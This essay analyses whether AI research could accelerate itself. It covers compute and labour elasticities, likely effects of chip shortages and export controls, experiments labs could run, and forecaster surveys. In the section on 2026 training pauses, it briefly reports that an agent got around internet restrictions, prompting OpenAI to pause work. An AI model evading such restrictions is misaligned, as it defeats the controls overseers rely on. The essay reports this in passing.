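The compute-heavy and labour-heavy versions of recent history both fit the growth rates that Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated for OpenAI. If compute stops growing, only the labour part of research input still grows. With labour still growing at 0.85 a year, the growth rate of software efficiency tends towards

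r × (1 − compute elasticity) × 0.85

In the compute-heavy version this is 0.96 × 0.33 × 0.85, or about 0.27, so software efficiency rises 1.3-fold a year. In the labour-heavy version it is 1.23 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.94, so efficiency rises 2.6-fold a year. Before the slowdown, efficiency rose threefold a year in both versions.

These figures assume that the compute elasticity stays the same as labour outgrows compute. Whitfill and Wu's data could not settle whether it does. Suppose the elasticity is 0.67 today, as in the compute-heavy version. Growth in software efficiency then falls towards zero if labour and compute are of little use without each other. If labour can readily replace compute, research input ends up growing as fast as labour, and software efficiency rises 2.3-fold a year. A long freeze could therefore show that supporters of self-acceleration are right, even if compute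 matters a great deal now.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models who thought that a sudden tenfold increase in compute would make the programme perhaps five times faster. This fits the compute-heavy version, which predicts a 4.7-fold speed-up if λ is 1, compared with 1.3-fold for the labour-heavy version. But it is one person's guess, and it concerns human researchers.

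### Why the first year could mislead

Software progress would not drop to its new rate at once. A laboratory whose compute stops growing still has all its chips, so on the first day it works as fast as before. Its pace falls only as ideas get harder to find faster than extra labour can make up for. The research equation gives the speed of the fall:

percentage change in the growth rate, per year = β × (long-run rate − current rate)

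The table shows the yearly gain in software efficiency with β set to 0.5, which is an illustration.

| Year after compute stops growing | Compute-heavy version | Labour-heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Second | 2.0-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Third | 1.8-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Long run | 1.3-fold | 2.6-fold |

The first-year gains differ by only about 15 percent. With β at 0.2 they would be even closer, at 2.8-fold and 3.0-fold. Suppose researchers can measure a year's gain with a typical error of about 30 percent, which is optimistic. A result exactly matching the labour-heavy version would then favour it by a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in the first year and 2.4 in the third. In the long run, the ratio for a single year's measurement would be about 12.

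Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expect a faster adjustment, with a half-life "on the order of months", because inputs are growing so quickly. But a freeze would remove much of that growth. With β at 1, the half-life near the long-run rate is about eight months at the old pace of progress, but 2.6 years in the compute-heavy version after compute stops growing.

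The table also assumes that labour grows only at its old pace. If AI did all the research, labour would instead grow in step with software efficiency. With β at 0.5, and ignoring any sudden jump when AI takes over, the yearly gain in the labour-heavy version would still rise only from 3.0-fold to 3.1-fold in the first year and 3.3-fold in the second. In the compute-heavy version, it would fall to 2.5-fold and then 2.0-fold. Unless r is well above the threshold, supporters of self-acceleration should therefore expect progress to hold steady at first. In the earlier illustration, the single year in which a laboratory holds its compute constant may be too short to show a speed-up even if there is one.

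### Shortages of chips, memory and power

A compute shortage that held back all the leading laboratories would come closest to the calculation. The input-driven account predicts that software progress would slow over the following years even if AI did more and more of the research, while the self-acceleration account predicts that it would hold steady or speed up once AI did most of the research. The essay *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* counts continued acceleration after chip supplies approach their limits as strong evidence for such a takeoff.

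Compute growth has slowed but not stopped. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Yet Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These two companies and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could keep increasing their compute during a shortage by taking a larger share.

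Power and construction could still become limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. According to an April 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre expansion but probably would not derail it. A memory shortage would have a similar effect, leaving laboratories with fewer usable chips than they had planned for.

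A longer slowdown may be coming. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that training runs will reach about nine months by around 2027, and that extending them past that length won't be worthwhile. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger clusters take longer to build, and that investors unsure of their returns will expand in steps, checking how products sell before paying for more.

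That caution among investors complicates the test. If AI progress disappoints, investors may buy fewer chips, and progress and compute would then slow together even though the lack of compute did not cause the disappointment. A shortage caused by a war, a factory fire or a failed power connection would be better evidence, because such events have little to do with the state of AI research.

Whitfill and colleagues have already worked out what the input-driven account predicts for a partial slowdown. They assume that compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, which rules out a self-sustaining acceleration. METR's time horizon then grows in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the horizon. When they add human researchers to the model, the fall is about 45 percent. (They seem to have given labour the weight of 0.67 that Ho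 and Whitfill estimated for compute. Correcting this would bring the figure closer to 50.)

Whitfill and colleagues then apply their model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under the model, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If horizons stayed on their old trend through such a slowdown, a prediction made years earlier from this version of the input-driven account would be wrong. But METR would need much longer tasks to measure those horizons. The model also assumes a steady relationship between training compute and time horizon, which the researchers checked in only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

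The two fitted versions' predictions differ less under a partial slowdown than under a freeze. If the growth rate of compute halved and that of labour stayed the same, yearly growth in software efficiency would tend towards 2.0-fold in the compute-heavy version and 2.8-fold in the labour-heavy one.

Other changes could hide the effect of a compute shortage. A laboratory could move chips from serving customers to research, or from training to experiments, so that its research compute kept growing while its total did not. It could also work through ideas it had stored up while compute was growing. Newer chips can also improve faster at running AI agents than at raw computation. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Flat computing power could therefore still support a growing number of AI agents doing research.

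Laboratories might also change the direction of their research if training compute stopped growing. Algorithms that help mainly in larger models would yield less, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have developed them because they expected ever larger training runs. Under a lasting limit, they might look for algorithms that do more with small runs. An early slump would then overstate how much progress depends on compute, while stored ideas would make early results understate it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expected a similar shift towards specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, but thought efficiency gains were unlikely to make up fully for slower compute growth.

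### Laboratories limited by export controls

Export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese laboratories can buy, so laboratories with different amounts of compute can be compared at the same time. In the research equation, if two laboratories' software improves at the same rate, their efficiency levels are proportional to F^r. Suppose one laboratory has the same staff as the other but a tenth of the research compute, and neither learns from the other. In the compute-heavy version, its software is 4.4 times less efficient, or about 16 months behind if efficiency triples each year. In the labour-heavy version, it is only three months behind.

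Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier with much less training compute. DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months. A commenter on the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that a later DeepSeek model and Moonshot's Kimi K2 each used 100 to 200 times less compute than GPT-4.5 in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. At first sight, this fits the labour-heavy version.

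But a laboratory that copies the leader can stay a few months behind on either account. It can read published research and use distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. He thinks fast software progress makes DeepSeek's result less surprising, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. A laboratory could also have more compute than outsiders believe if it used smuggled chips or rented chips abroad. Catching up is therefore weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio probably not far above 1.

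The evidence would be much stronger if laboratories with little compute repeatedly made important discoveries first and better-equipped rivals adopted them later. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* grades such contributions as strong evidence, whether they come from universities or from Chinese companies under effective export controls, but warns that a leading laboratory may already have made the same discovery in secret. Some evidence also counts against the idea. In a guest post for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale tend to need the most compute to find and test.

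Even a good record of such discoveries would mainly show that human researchers can make them with few chips. That would lower estimates of the compute elasticity, but supporters would still have to show that AI can do the same work.

### Companies that keep up with richer rivals

Anthropic competed successfully with OpenAI while spending less on compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The essay on software-only takeoff rates this kind of success with less compute as medium-strength evidence.

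That seems too generous. With half of a rival's research compute and the same staff, a laboratory would be about five months behind in the compute-heavy version and one month behind in the labour-heavy version. Better researchers, better data or a decision to concentrate on coding could close a five-month gap. People also notice Anthropic because it succeeded. A fair comparison would include well-equipped laboratories that fell behind and poorly equipped ones that failed, since one of many small companies with talented staff could succeed by luck.

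Anthropic is also becoming a poor example. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If it keeps its position, the extra compute will be an obvious explanation.

### GPT-5's smaller training run

GPT-5 seemed to be a case of progress without more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet the newer model did better on many useful tasks, including coding. OpenAI had focused on post-training, the training that follows pre-training. With new reasoning techniques, a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

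But that comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on all research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* explains that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took only about a tenth of its research and development compute. OpenAI therefore had more compute for finding better methods, which must be true if the input-driven account is right. But GPT-5 fits the self-acceleration account just as well, so the likelihood ratio for the main dispute is close to 1.

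GPT-5 is better evidence on the narrower question of whether software gains depend on ever larger training runs. Ho observes that capabilities improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explain this more easily than algorithms that work best at large scale. Labs may not be able to repeat this, though. They could expand post-training without adding much to total compute because it had used only about a hundredth as much as pre-training. In September 2025 Epoch AI thought that this rate of expansion could last little more than a year.

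### The training pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. According to its post *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, after an agent got around internet restrictions.

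Pauses this short reveal almost nothing about software progress. Suppose a laboratory left half of its research compute unused for two weeks. With β at 0.5, the pace of progress would immediately fall by 20 percent in the compute-heavy version and 4 percent in the labour-heavy version. After the two weeks, software efficiency in either version would be less than 1 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, a difference far too small to measure.

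A longer pause like the one in September has another problem. AI systems need tools to write code and run experiments, so stopping tool-using inference halts their research as well as training, and both accounts then predict slower progress. A pause that stopped large experiments but let AI systems continue their research would be more useful, provided the laboratory did not move the unused chips to other research. Staff could also prepare experiments during the pause, and a burst of progress afterwards might make up for some of the delay.

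### What laboratories would have to publish

A supply shortage lasting several years has the best chance of producing a large likelihood ratio, but outsiders could not interpret it from the figures companies now publish. Laboratories would need to report each quarter how much compute they use for experiments, final training runs and AI agents doing research. Spending in dollars is not enough, because a shortage can raise chip prices while the number of chips stays flat. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for a count of researchers separate from other staff, and for software efficiency at several training scales, which would show whether efficiency gains depend on larger runs.

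Two further records would help rule out other explanations. A record of when researchers first proposed and tested each important idea would show whether progress during a shortage came from new work or from a backlog of earlier ideas. A list of the outside models whose outputs a laboratory used in training would help distinguish its own discoveries from copying.

Labs would have to start reporting before the shortage, because the test measures a change from the earlier pace. They would not have to reveal the size of their clusters, since the freeze calculation uses growth rates and the share of research spending that goes to compute. A lab could set each input to 100 in the first quarter and publish how it changed from there.

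## Which experiments could separate AI labour from compute?

A laboratory can learn how much its research depends on compute without waiting for a chip shortage. It can change the compute or the AI labour available to some of its teams, keep the other input fixed, and compare the results within months. If it picks those teams at random, talent and choice of project should differ between the groups only by chance.

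The compute elasticity is especially worth measuring, because estimates of r can't settle the dispute without it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, with wide margins of error. In the Cobb-Douglas form, the software loop sustains itself if (1 − compute elasticity) × r is above 1. Every r in that range is high enough at the labour-heavy version's elasticity of 0.10, but none is at the compute-heavy version's 0.67. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and ask for more data.

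### Giving teams different compute budgets

In the most direct experiment, a laboratory randomly assigns each research team its usual compute for experiments, half of it, or a tenth of it, for six months. Staff numbers and access to AI agents stay the same. The chips that run the agents need a separate budget, or a team short of compute could switch off some agents to run more experiments. Tadepalli leaves the question of how a laboratory would divide chips between these uses to future research.

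The experiment measures how much each team's methods improve software efficiency. A separate group adds the methods to a standard training recipe and measures how much less compute the recipe needs to reach a fixed level of capability. Counting experiments or papers would be misleading, since a team with little compute may run fewer but better-chosen experiments.

Supporters of the self-acceleration account would expect small losses. In the labour-heavy version, half the compute means about 7 percent less output, and a tenth means 21 percent less. Supporters of the input-driven account would expect losses closer to the compute-heavy version's 37 and 79 percent. (These figures assume that output is proportional to research input.)

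Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour as well as compute, which would reveal more than randomising compute alone. To save money, they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. Some teams at each level of compute would get enough extra AI agents to double their total labour. The table shows how much their output would rise in three illustrations, all with a compute elasticity of 0.67 at today's mix of inputs.

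| How labour and compute combine | Gain with usual compute | Gain with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Each is of little use without the other | 20% | 2% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 26% | 26% |
| Labour can readily replace compute | 29% | 57% |

The three cases are easy to tell apart only when compute is scarce. Comparing teams with different amounts of compute matters because an AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips would have very little compute per researcher. If extra agents are nearly useless to teams with a tenth of the compute, that supports the input-driven account. If those teams benefit more than teams with more compute, a high compute elasticity today is no longer a strong objection to self-acceleration.

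Cunningham and colleagues also propose a much cheaper survey that would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In the compute-heavy case, the answers should be about 26 percent for twice the researchers and 59 percent for twice the compute. In the labour-heavy case, they should be about 87 and 7 percent. But the answers would be opinions, and staff have tended to overestimate how much AI helps them.

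### How precise does the result have to be?

Suppose teams with half the usual compute produce 35 percent less than teams with all of it. An elasticity of 0.67 predicts a 37 percent drop and an elasticity of 0.10 predicts a 7 percent drop, so the result would favour 0.67. The strength of this evidence depends on the standard error, the typical distance between a measured effect and the true one.

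If errors follow a bell curve and the standard error is 10 percentage points, the result is 0.2 standard errors from one prediction and 2.8 from the other. The likelihood ratio in favour of 0.67 is then

exp[(2.8² − 0.2²) / 2] ≈ 49

Doubling the standard error to 20 points halves both distances and lowers the ratio to about 2.6, so the same observed cut becomes weak evidence instead of strong.

Research output varies a great deal between teams, so a precise estimate requires many of them. If the output of similar teams typically differs from the average by 50 percent, a standard error of 10 percentage points takes about 50 teams in each group. With 12 or 13 in each, it is about 20 points. A laboratory needs fewer teams if it observes each one under both budgets. If the correlation between a team's output in one period and the next is 0.75, about 13 teams are enough for a standard error of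 10 points. The order of the budgets should be random, because a team that has just had plenty of compute may still be using ideas it tested then.

A bigger cut in compute also makes the two predictions easier to tell apart. With a tenth of the compute, they are 58 percentage points apart instead of 30. An observed fall of 77 percent would then favour 0.67 by about 50 to 1, even with a standard error of 20 points.

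These ratios compare two values of the compute elasticity, and the ratio between the two accounts of AI progress is much closer to 1. Someone can accept an elasticity of 0.67 and still believe in self-acceleration, because r might be above 3 or labour might replace compute more easily as it becomes abundant. For example, if an elasticity of 0.67 has a probability of 40 percent on the self-acceleration account and 80 percent on the input-driven account, and 0.10 is the only alternative, then a result that favours 0.67 by a ratio of 49 favours the input-driven account by only about 2. An equally clear result for 0.10 would favour self-acceleration by about 2.8. This is another reason to vary labour and compute together, since doing so tests whether labour can replace compute and leaves fewer ways to accept the result without changing one's belief.

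### Existing estimates of how far labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu used company records to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how readily a company shifts from one to the other when their relative price changes. If it is above 1, labour can readily replace compute. If it is below 1, adding more of one helps less and less without more of the other. They had 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

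Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. If compute and labour were complements, the share spent on people would have grown instead, to stop labour from holding back research. The first specification therefore gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. The second specification counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. As the models grew, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a larger share of their budgets on experiments. That makes labour and experiments look like strong complements, with an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

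Statistical error alone can't explain a gap that large. The answer depends on whether researchers need a certain amount of compute or a certain number of experiments at the frontier, which we can't tell from the spending data. Whitfill and Wu also had only one report of the ratio of research compute to training compute, for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed, because they in effect assumed that the number of possible frontier experiments stayed constant. A randomised experiment would avoid this problem, since the laboratory would set the compute budgets itself.

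Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates from guesses and some poll answers that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times slower once they had adapted. That corresponds to a compute elasticity of 0.40. His estimate falls between the slowdowns of 1.3 and 4.7 times implied by the two versions of recent history.

The conclusion depends heavily on that guess. With Greenblatt's figures for growth in labour, compute and software, (1 − compute elasticity) × r is 0.90, just below the threshold. If researchers would work 3 times slower, it falls to 0.72. He later came to think that a gain in software efficiency adds about twice as many doublings of AI labour as he had first assumed, which would raise the 0.90 to 1.8. The elasticity is therefore only one of the numbers that matter, though it is probably the easiest to measure by experiment.

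### Taking AI assistance away

A laboratory could measure what AI labour contributes by randomly assigning teams to work with its newest model, an older model or no AI for several months at a time. Each team would keep the same compute for experiments, and any chips freed by taking away a team's agents would stay idle. Otherwise a team that lost its agents would gain compute, and the experiment would underestimate how much the agents had helped.

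The outcome should again be research results rather than code or reviewers' opinions of ideas, because an idea can look good on paper and still fail when someone tests it. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found AI weak both at judging what to work on and at carrying it out.

Both camps expect research to slow down without AI, so they need to predict by how much. If AI makes staff four times as productive at their own tasks, withdrawing it cuts research output by 71 percent in the labour-heavy version and 37 percent in the compute-heavy one. But a 37 percent fall could also mean that the labour-heavy version is right and AI makes staff only 1.7 times as productive. Interpreting the withdrawal experiment therefore requires an estimate of the compute elasticity from the experiment with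 compute budgets.

Comparing an older model with a newer one bears more directly on self-acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at a 15 percent rise in research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, are one point apart, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if its research were 15 percent more productive with the newer model. An experiment could hardly distinguish that gain from the 9 percent that Cunningham and colleagues estimate. The difference would be easier to detect with two models five points apart, because the threshold would then be a doubling of research effort, while 9 percent per point would give a 54 percent gain.

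Someone who thinks AI progress is accelerating itself would expect a gain that is near or above the threshold and holds up as models improve, even with experiment compute fixed, while a sceptic would expect a smaller gain that shrinks as compute becomes the limit. Cunningham and colleagues say existing studies of AI's benefits don't report capability in a form that allows this comparison. They do cite evidence from Anthropic on one part of the work, choosing the next step in a research project. Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025.

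Taking AI away from people who rely on it could exaggerate its value. They may have let their skills lapse or planned projects that only make sense with agents, so the first weeks should probably be excluded from the results. Comparing two models avoids much of this problem, because every team keeps some assistance. Each period also has to be long enough for a project to run from idea to result, or one model will get credit for work that another began.

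### Testing small-scale methods in large runs

Researchers with few chips can still make fast progress if they can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. To test whether they can, a laboratory could collect methods that improved small training runs, choose some at random and try them in runs 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger. The choice should be random because laboratories normally scale up only their most promising ideas, so their records contain little evidence about the rest.

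Before each larger run, researchers would use the small-scale results to predict how much compute the methods would save. They would then check how accurate the predictions were and whether the methods that did best in small runs also did best in large ones. On the self-acceleration account, most gains should carry over or at least change predictably. On the input-driven account, many gains should disappear at scale, and some of the most valuable methods should look unpromising in small runs.

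Accurate predictions would not be enough, however. In the second specification by Whitfill and Wu, the number of useful experiments is

x × research compute / compute of one frontier training run

where x measures how far researchers can extrapolate. If runs a thousandth of the frontier size give reliable answers, x is 1,000. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant x, however high, leaves the condition for an intelligence explosion unchanged, so AI labour has to keep raising it.

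That suggests an additional treatment in which several groups get identical small-run results but different amounts of AI labour, and each predicts the results of the large runs. If groups with ten times as much AI labour make much better predictions, AI researchers have a way around the shortage of experiments. If every group predicts equally well, the extra labour has not helped, and the fixed ratio remains an obstacle.

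#### Gains that grow with scale

The best-known evidence for the input-driven prediction is a comparison in which transformers' advantage over an older design grew as training runs got larger. Ho's essay for Epoch AI says that extending this trend to recent frontier runs gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold. Almost all of the measured gain came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Other innovations added little and did not become more valuable with scale.

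The rate of software progress then depends on the size of the models used to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues report the study's estimates as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At those rates, five years of the same research would produce about an eightfold gain in small runs and a nearly 100-fold gain in large ones.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean for AI researchers working with fixed compute. In this case, capability equals training compute multiplied by software quality, but software quality counts only up to the level of training compute. If training compute is 100, raising software quality from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising software quality further does nothing until the laboratory has more compute, however many researchers it has.

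Real progress is unlikely to stop so sharply, and the evidence for gains that grow with scale has a large gap. Ho notes that the transformer study extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, since its largest experiments used 10^18 calculations and frontier runs use at least 10^23. Its results could change with scale. Still, testimony from inside laboratories also suggests that the value of an innovation depends on scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Two important methods, learning from human feedback and training models to reason, would probably have seemed a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2.

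However, Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and think more research could plausibly improve such extrapolation. An experiment could also check whether past methods suit large runs only because laboratories were looking for methods that did. Some teams would try to improve runs of a fixed small size, while others worked on runs that keep growing. If the teams with small runs keep making progress at their own scale, a limit on training compute is less of an obstacle than the historical record suggests.

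### Separating better data from better algorithms

Measured software progress includes better training data as well as better algorithms. Ho doubts that algorithms alone can explain the speed of this progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so progress of tenfold a year would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency between them. He doesn't think their designs look different enough to explain a gain that large. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the gain came from data, as laboratories replaced raw web pages with filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the skills they wanted.

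A laboratory could measure the separate contributions of data and algorithms by training models on all four combinations of old and new data with old and new algorithms, at several scales. It would test the models on problems that appear in neither dataset and convert the differences in capability into compute savings. If, hypothetically, new algorithms alone save a factor of 3, new data alone a factor of 5, and both together a factor of 30, then the remaining factor of 2 comes from combining them. The two sides of the debate would need to agree beforehand how to count that factor.

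A large contribution from data could support either camp. If laboratories have to pay human experts for the data, progress depends on growing inputs of staff and money. But if AI systems can produce the data, progress may continue without larger training runs. Ho thinks better training environments, in which models practise tasks and receive automatic feedback, might even drive an intelligence explosion by themselves.

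The experiment therefore needs to separate data by origin. One set of models would train on data that AI systems produced with a fixed amount of compute. Another set would also train on data from paid experts and larger models. People who think AI progress is accelerating itself would predict that the AI-made data provide most of the gain, and that newer AI systems keep making better data with the same compute. Sceptics would predict that the gain mostly disappears without the experts and larger models. The experiment also has to count the compute used to train any larger model whose outputs went into the data. Otherwise, progress that depends on a big training run would look like a pure improvement in software.

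Results may also differ between subjects. Chan and colleagues note that models can learn mathematics and coding from their own attempts because a computer can quickly check the answers, whereas biology may need slow and costly real-world feedback. AI research is somewhere in between, because small changes to a training program are quick to test but new approaches to training a frontier model take much longer. Cunningham and colleagues add that filtering web text looks like a one-time gain, while data for later stages of training may be easier to keep producing and to automate. A laboratory should therefore test several generations of data to see whether the gains are running out.

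### What the experiments would cost

Testing a method takes an enormous amount of compute if only a frontier-sized run can show whether it works. Testing one method at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of frontier size takes about 11 percent of the compute of a full run. Testing 20 methods this way takes more than two full runs, not counting repeats to measure random variation. Stopping at a hundredth reduces the total for 20 methods to about a fifth of one run, but the gains could still change over the remaining hundredfold increase in size. A practical compromise is to test many methods up to a hundredth of frontier size and a random few beyond that.

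Another drawback of the budget experiment is that a laboratory has to withhold compute from researchers who could use it. Giving the unused chips to other teams in the experiment would raise those teams' output and exaggerate the effect of the cut. The laboratory could limit the loss by using the chips to serve customers, which would earn money.

### When teams share what they learn

Teams in the same laboratory read one another's results and use the same code. A team with half the compute can adopt a method that a better-equipped team has tested, and a team without AI can use software that another team's agents wrote. Both kinds of sharing make the effects of compute and AI labour look smaller than they are.

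Borrowed results can reverse the conclusion. If the correct elasticity is 0.67 but borrowed results offset half of the loss, the measured cut is about 18 percent instead of 37. With a standard error of 10 points, that measurement would be about three times as likely under the wrong elasticity, 0.10, as under the correct one. Adding more teams would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

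Laboratories could reduce sharing by having teams work on separate problems and withhold their results until the experiment ends. But research without sharing is less realistic and probably less productive. Randomising whole laboratories would give a cleaner comparison, but there are too few at the frontier for a precise answer. A partial solution is to record which outside methods each team used and have evaluators measure the team's own contributions separately.

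### From thousands of researchers to millions

The hardest objection is that doubling a team's AI labour may reveal little about what millions of AI researchers could do. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 to do a day of human research. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. Leading companies employ thousands, and economists have mostly tested the standard research equation on much smaller changes, with inputs that grew by a few percent a year.

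Davidson's argument about a ceiling shows how much this matters. When labour and compute are complements, labour alone can raise research output only so far, because eventually the researchers have every idea they could use and are all waiting for experiments. With compute fixed, the limit is

maximum output / current output = (1 / c)^[s / (1 − s)]

where c is the compute elasticity today and s is the elasticity of substitution, which must be below 1. If c is 0.5 and s is 0.83, the limit is 32, close to the figure of about 30 in Forethought's example. If s is 0.5, it is only 2, so an unlimited number of perfect researchers could do no more than double the pace.

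The ceiling would be very hard to find by experimenting with compute budgets. In the table, which is again illustrative, the compute elasticity is 0.5 today.

| Elasticity of substitution | Loss of output with a tenth of the compute | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 68% | 32-fold | None |
| 0.90 | 71% | 17-fold | 512-fold |
| 0.83 | 72% | 10-fold | 32-fold |

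Distinguishing the three results in the first column would take a standard error of about one percentage point, which no experiment on a few dozen teams could achieve. Yet the same three cases give very different results once labour grows a thousandfold. Experiments of ordinary size could rule out a ceiling of 2, or show that extra labour is useless without compute, but they can't distinguish a ceiling of 32 from no ceiling.

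AI labour makes a more extreme test possible, because a laboratory can copy agents far more easily than it can hire people. It could choose a small research problem, fix the compute for experiments, and assign 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 agents to it. METR's study of agents that sped up the training of a small language model is a modest step in this direction. The agents' budget covered both their experiments and the cost of running the agents, so when their progress levelled off, they may have run out of good ideas rather than compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the agents quickly use up the easy improvements.

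A small problem may also run out of improvements sooner than AI research as a whole, so a plateau there would not prove that the wider field has one. Some discoveries have to come in order because each depends on the last. Ten thousand agents can't finish a chain of 20 week-long experiments in less than 20 weeks unless they shorten the experiments or skip some.

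## What would an agreed test look like?

An agreed test would start from results that people on each side have already said would change their minds. The most detailed list comes from a January 2026 post, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, which grades possible observations as strong, medium or weak evidence that AI could drive its own progress on existing hardware.

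Strong evidence would include continued acceleration as chip supplies approach their limits, or any good randomised trial showing that extra research labour brings compounding gains. Proof that methods found in small experiments, such as a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training), work in large ones would also be strong evidence. Large gains from AI coders would be weaker evidence, because the author thinks the main constraint after full automation would probably be research taste, the judgement of what is worth trying. Useful mathematical or conceptual work is also weak evidence, because AI might need a lot of compute to produce it. The author expects reasonably decisive evidence by 2030.

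All of these observations would raise the author's confidence, so by the averaging rule their absence must lower it. The post gives no probabilities, so nobody can work out by how much. In the discussion below the post, the author says that finding the returns to human research labour too low to sustain a takeoff would count against one.

Equally concrete statements from sceptics are harder to find. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. They doubt that recursive self-improvement (RSI) would lead to superintelligence. They concede that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved," but without defining what would count as achieving RSI or saying how much more likely.

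Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* differs somewhat from the input-driven account because it places the limit in the outside world. Developers of self-driving cars or travel-booking agents have to wait for real failures to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Someone who holds this view could see software research accelerate sharply and still expect slow progress in driving.

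Whitfill and colleagues predict how far a compute slowdown would slow the growth of METR's time horizon, which is the closest the input-driven side has come to a numerical commitment. But they left research labour out of their main model partly to keep it simple, so sceptics who give labour some weight could disown the prediction if it failed.

### A survey that asked for numbers

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute came closer to a usable test in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. It would count as tripling if effective compute grew by at least the same factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

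Effective compute combines hardware and software. The increase from an older model to a newer one is how many times the older model's compute developers would have needed to match the newer model using the older algorithms, with about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice the compute and its algorithms were twice as efficient, the increase is fourfold. Because no single benchmark covers models so far apart in capability, the definition relies on an imaginary panel of experts who compare the models' economic value.

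The median expert gave a tripling a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent. When the researchers asked them to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5 percent for experts and 18 percent for superforecasters. Both groups would have learned little from a high score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, since many of them already expected one by 2027.

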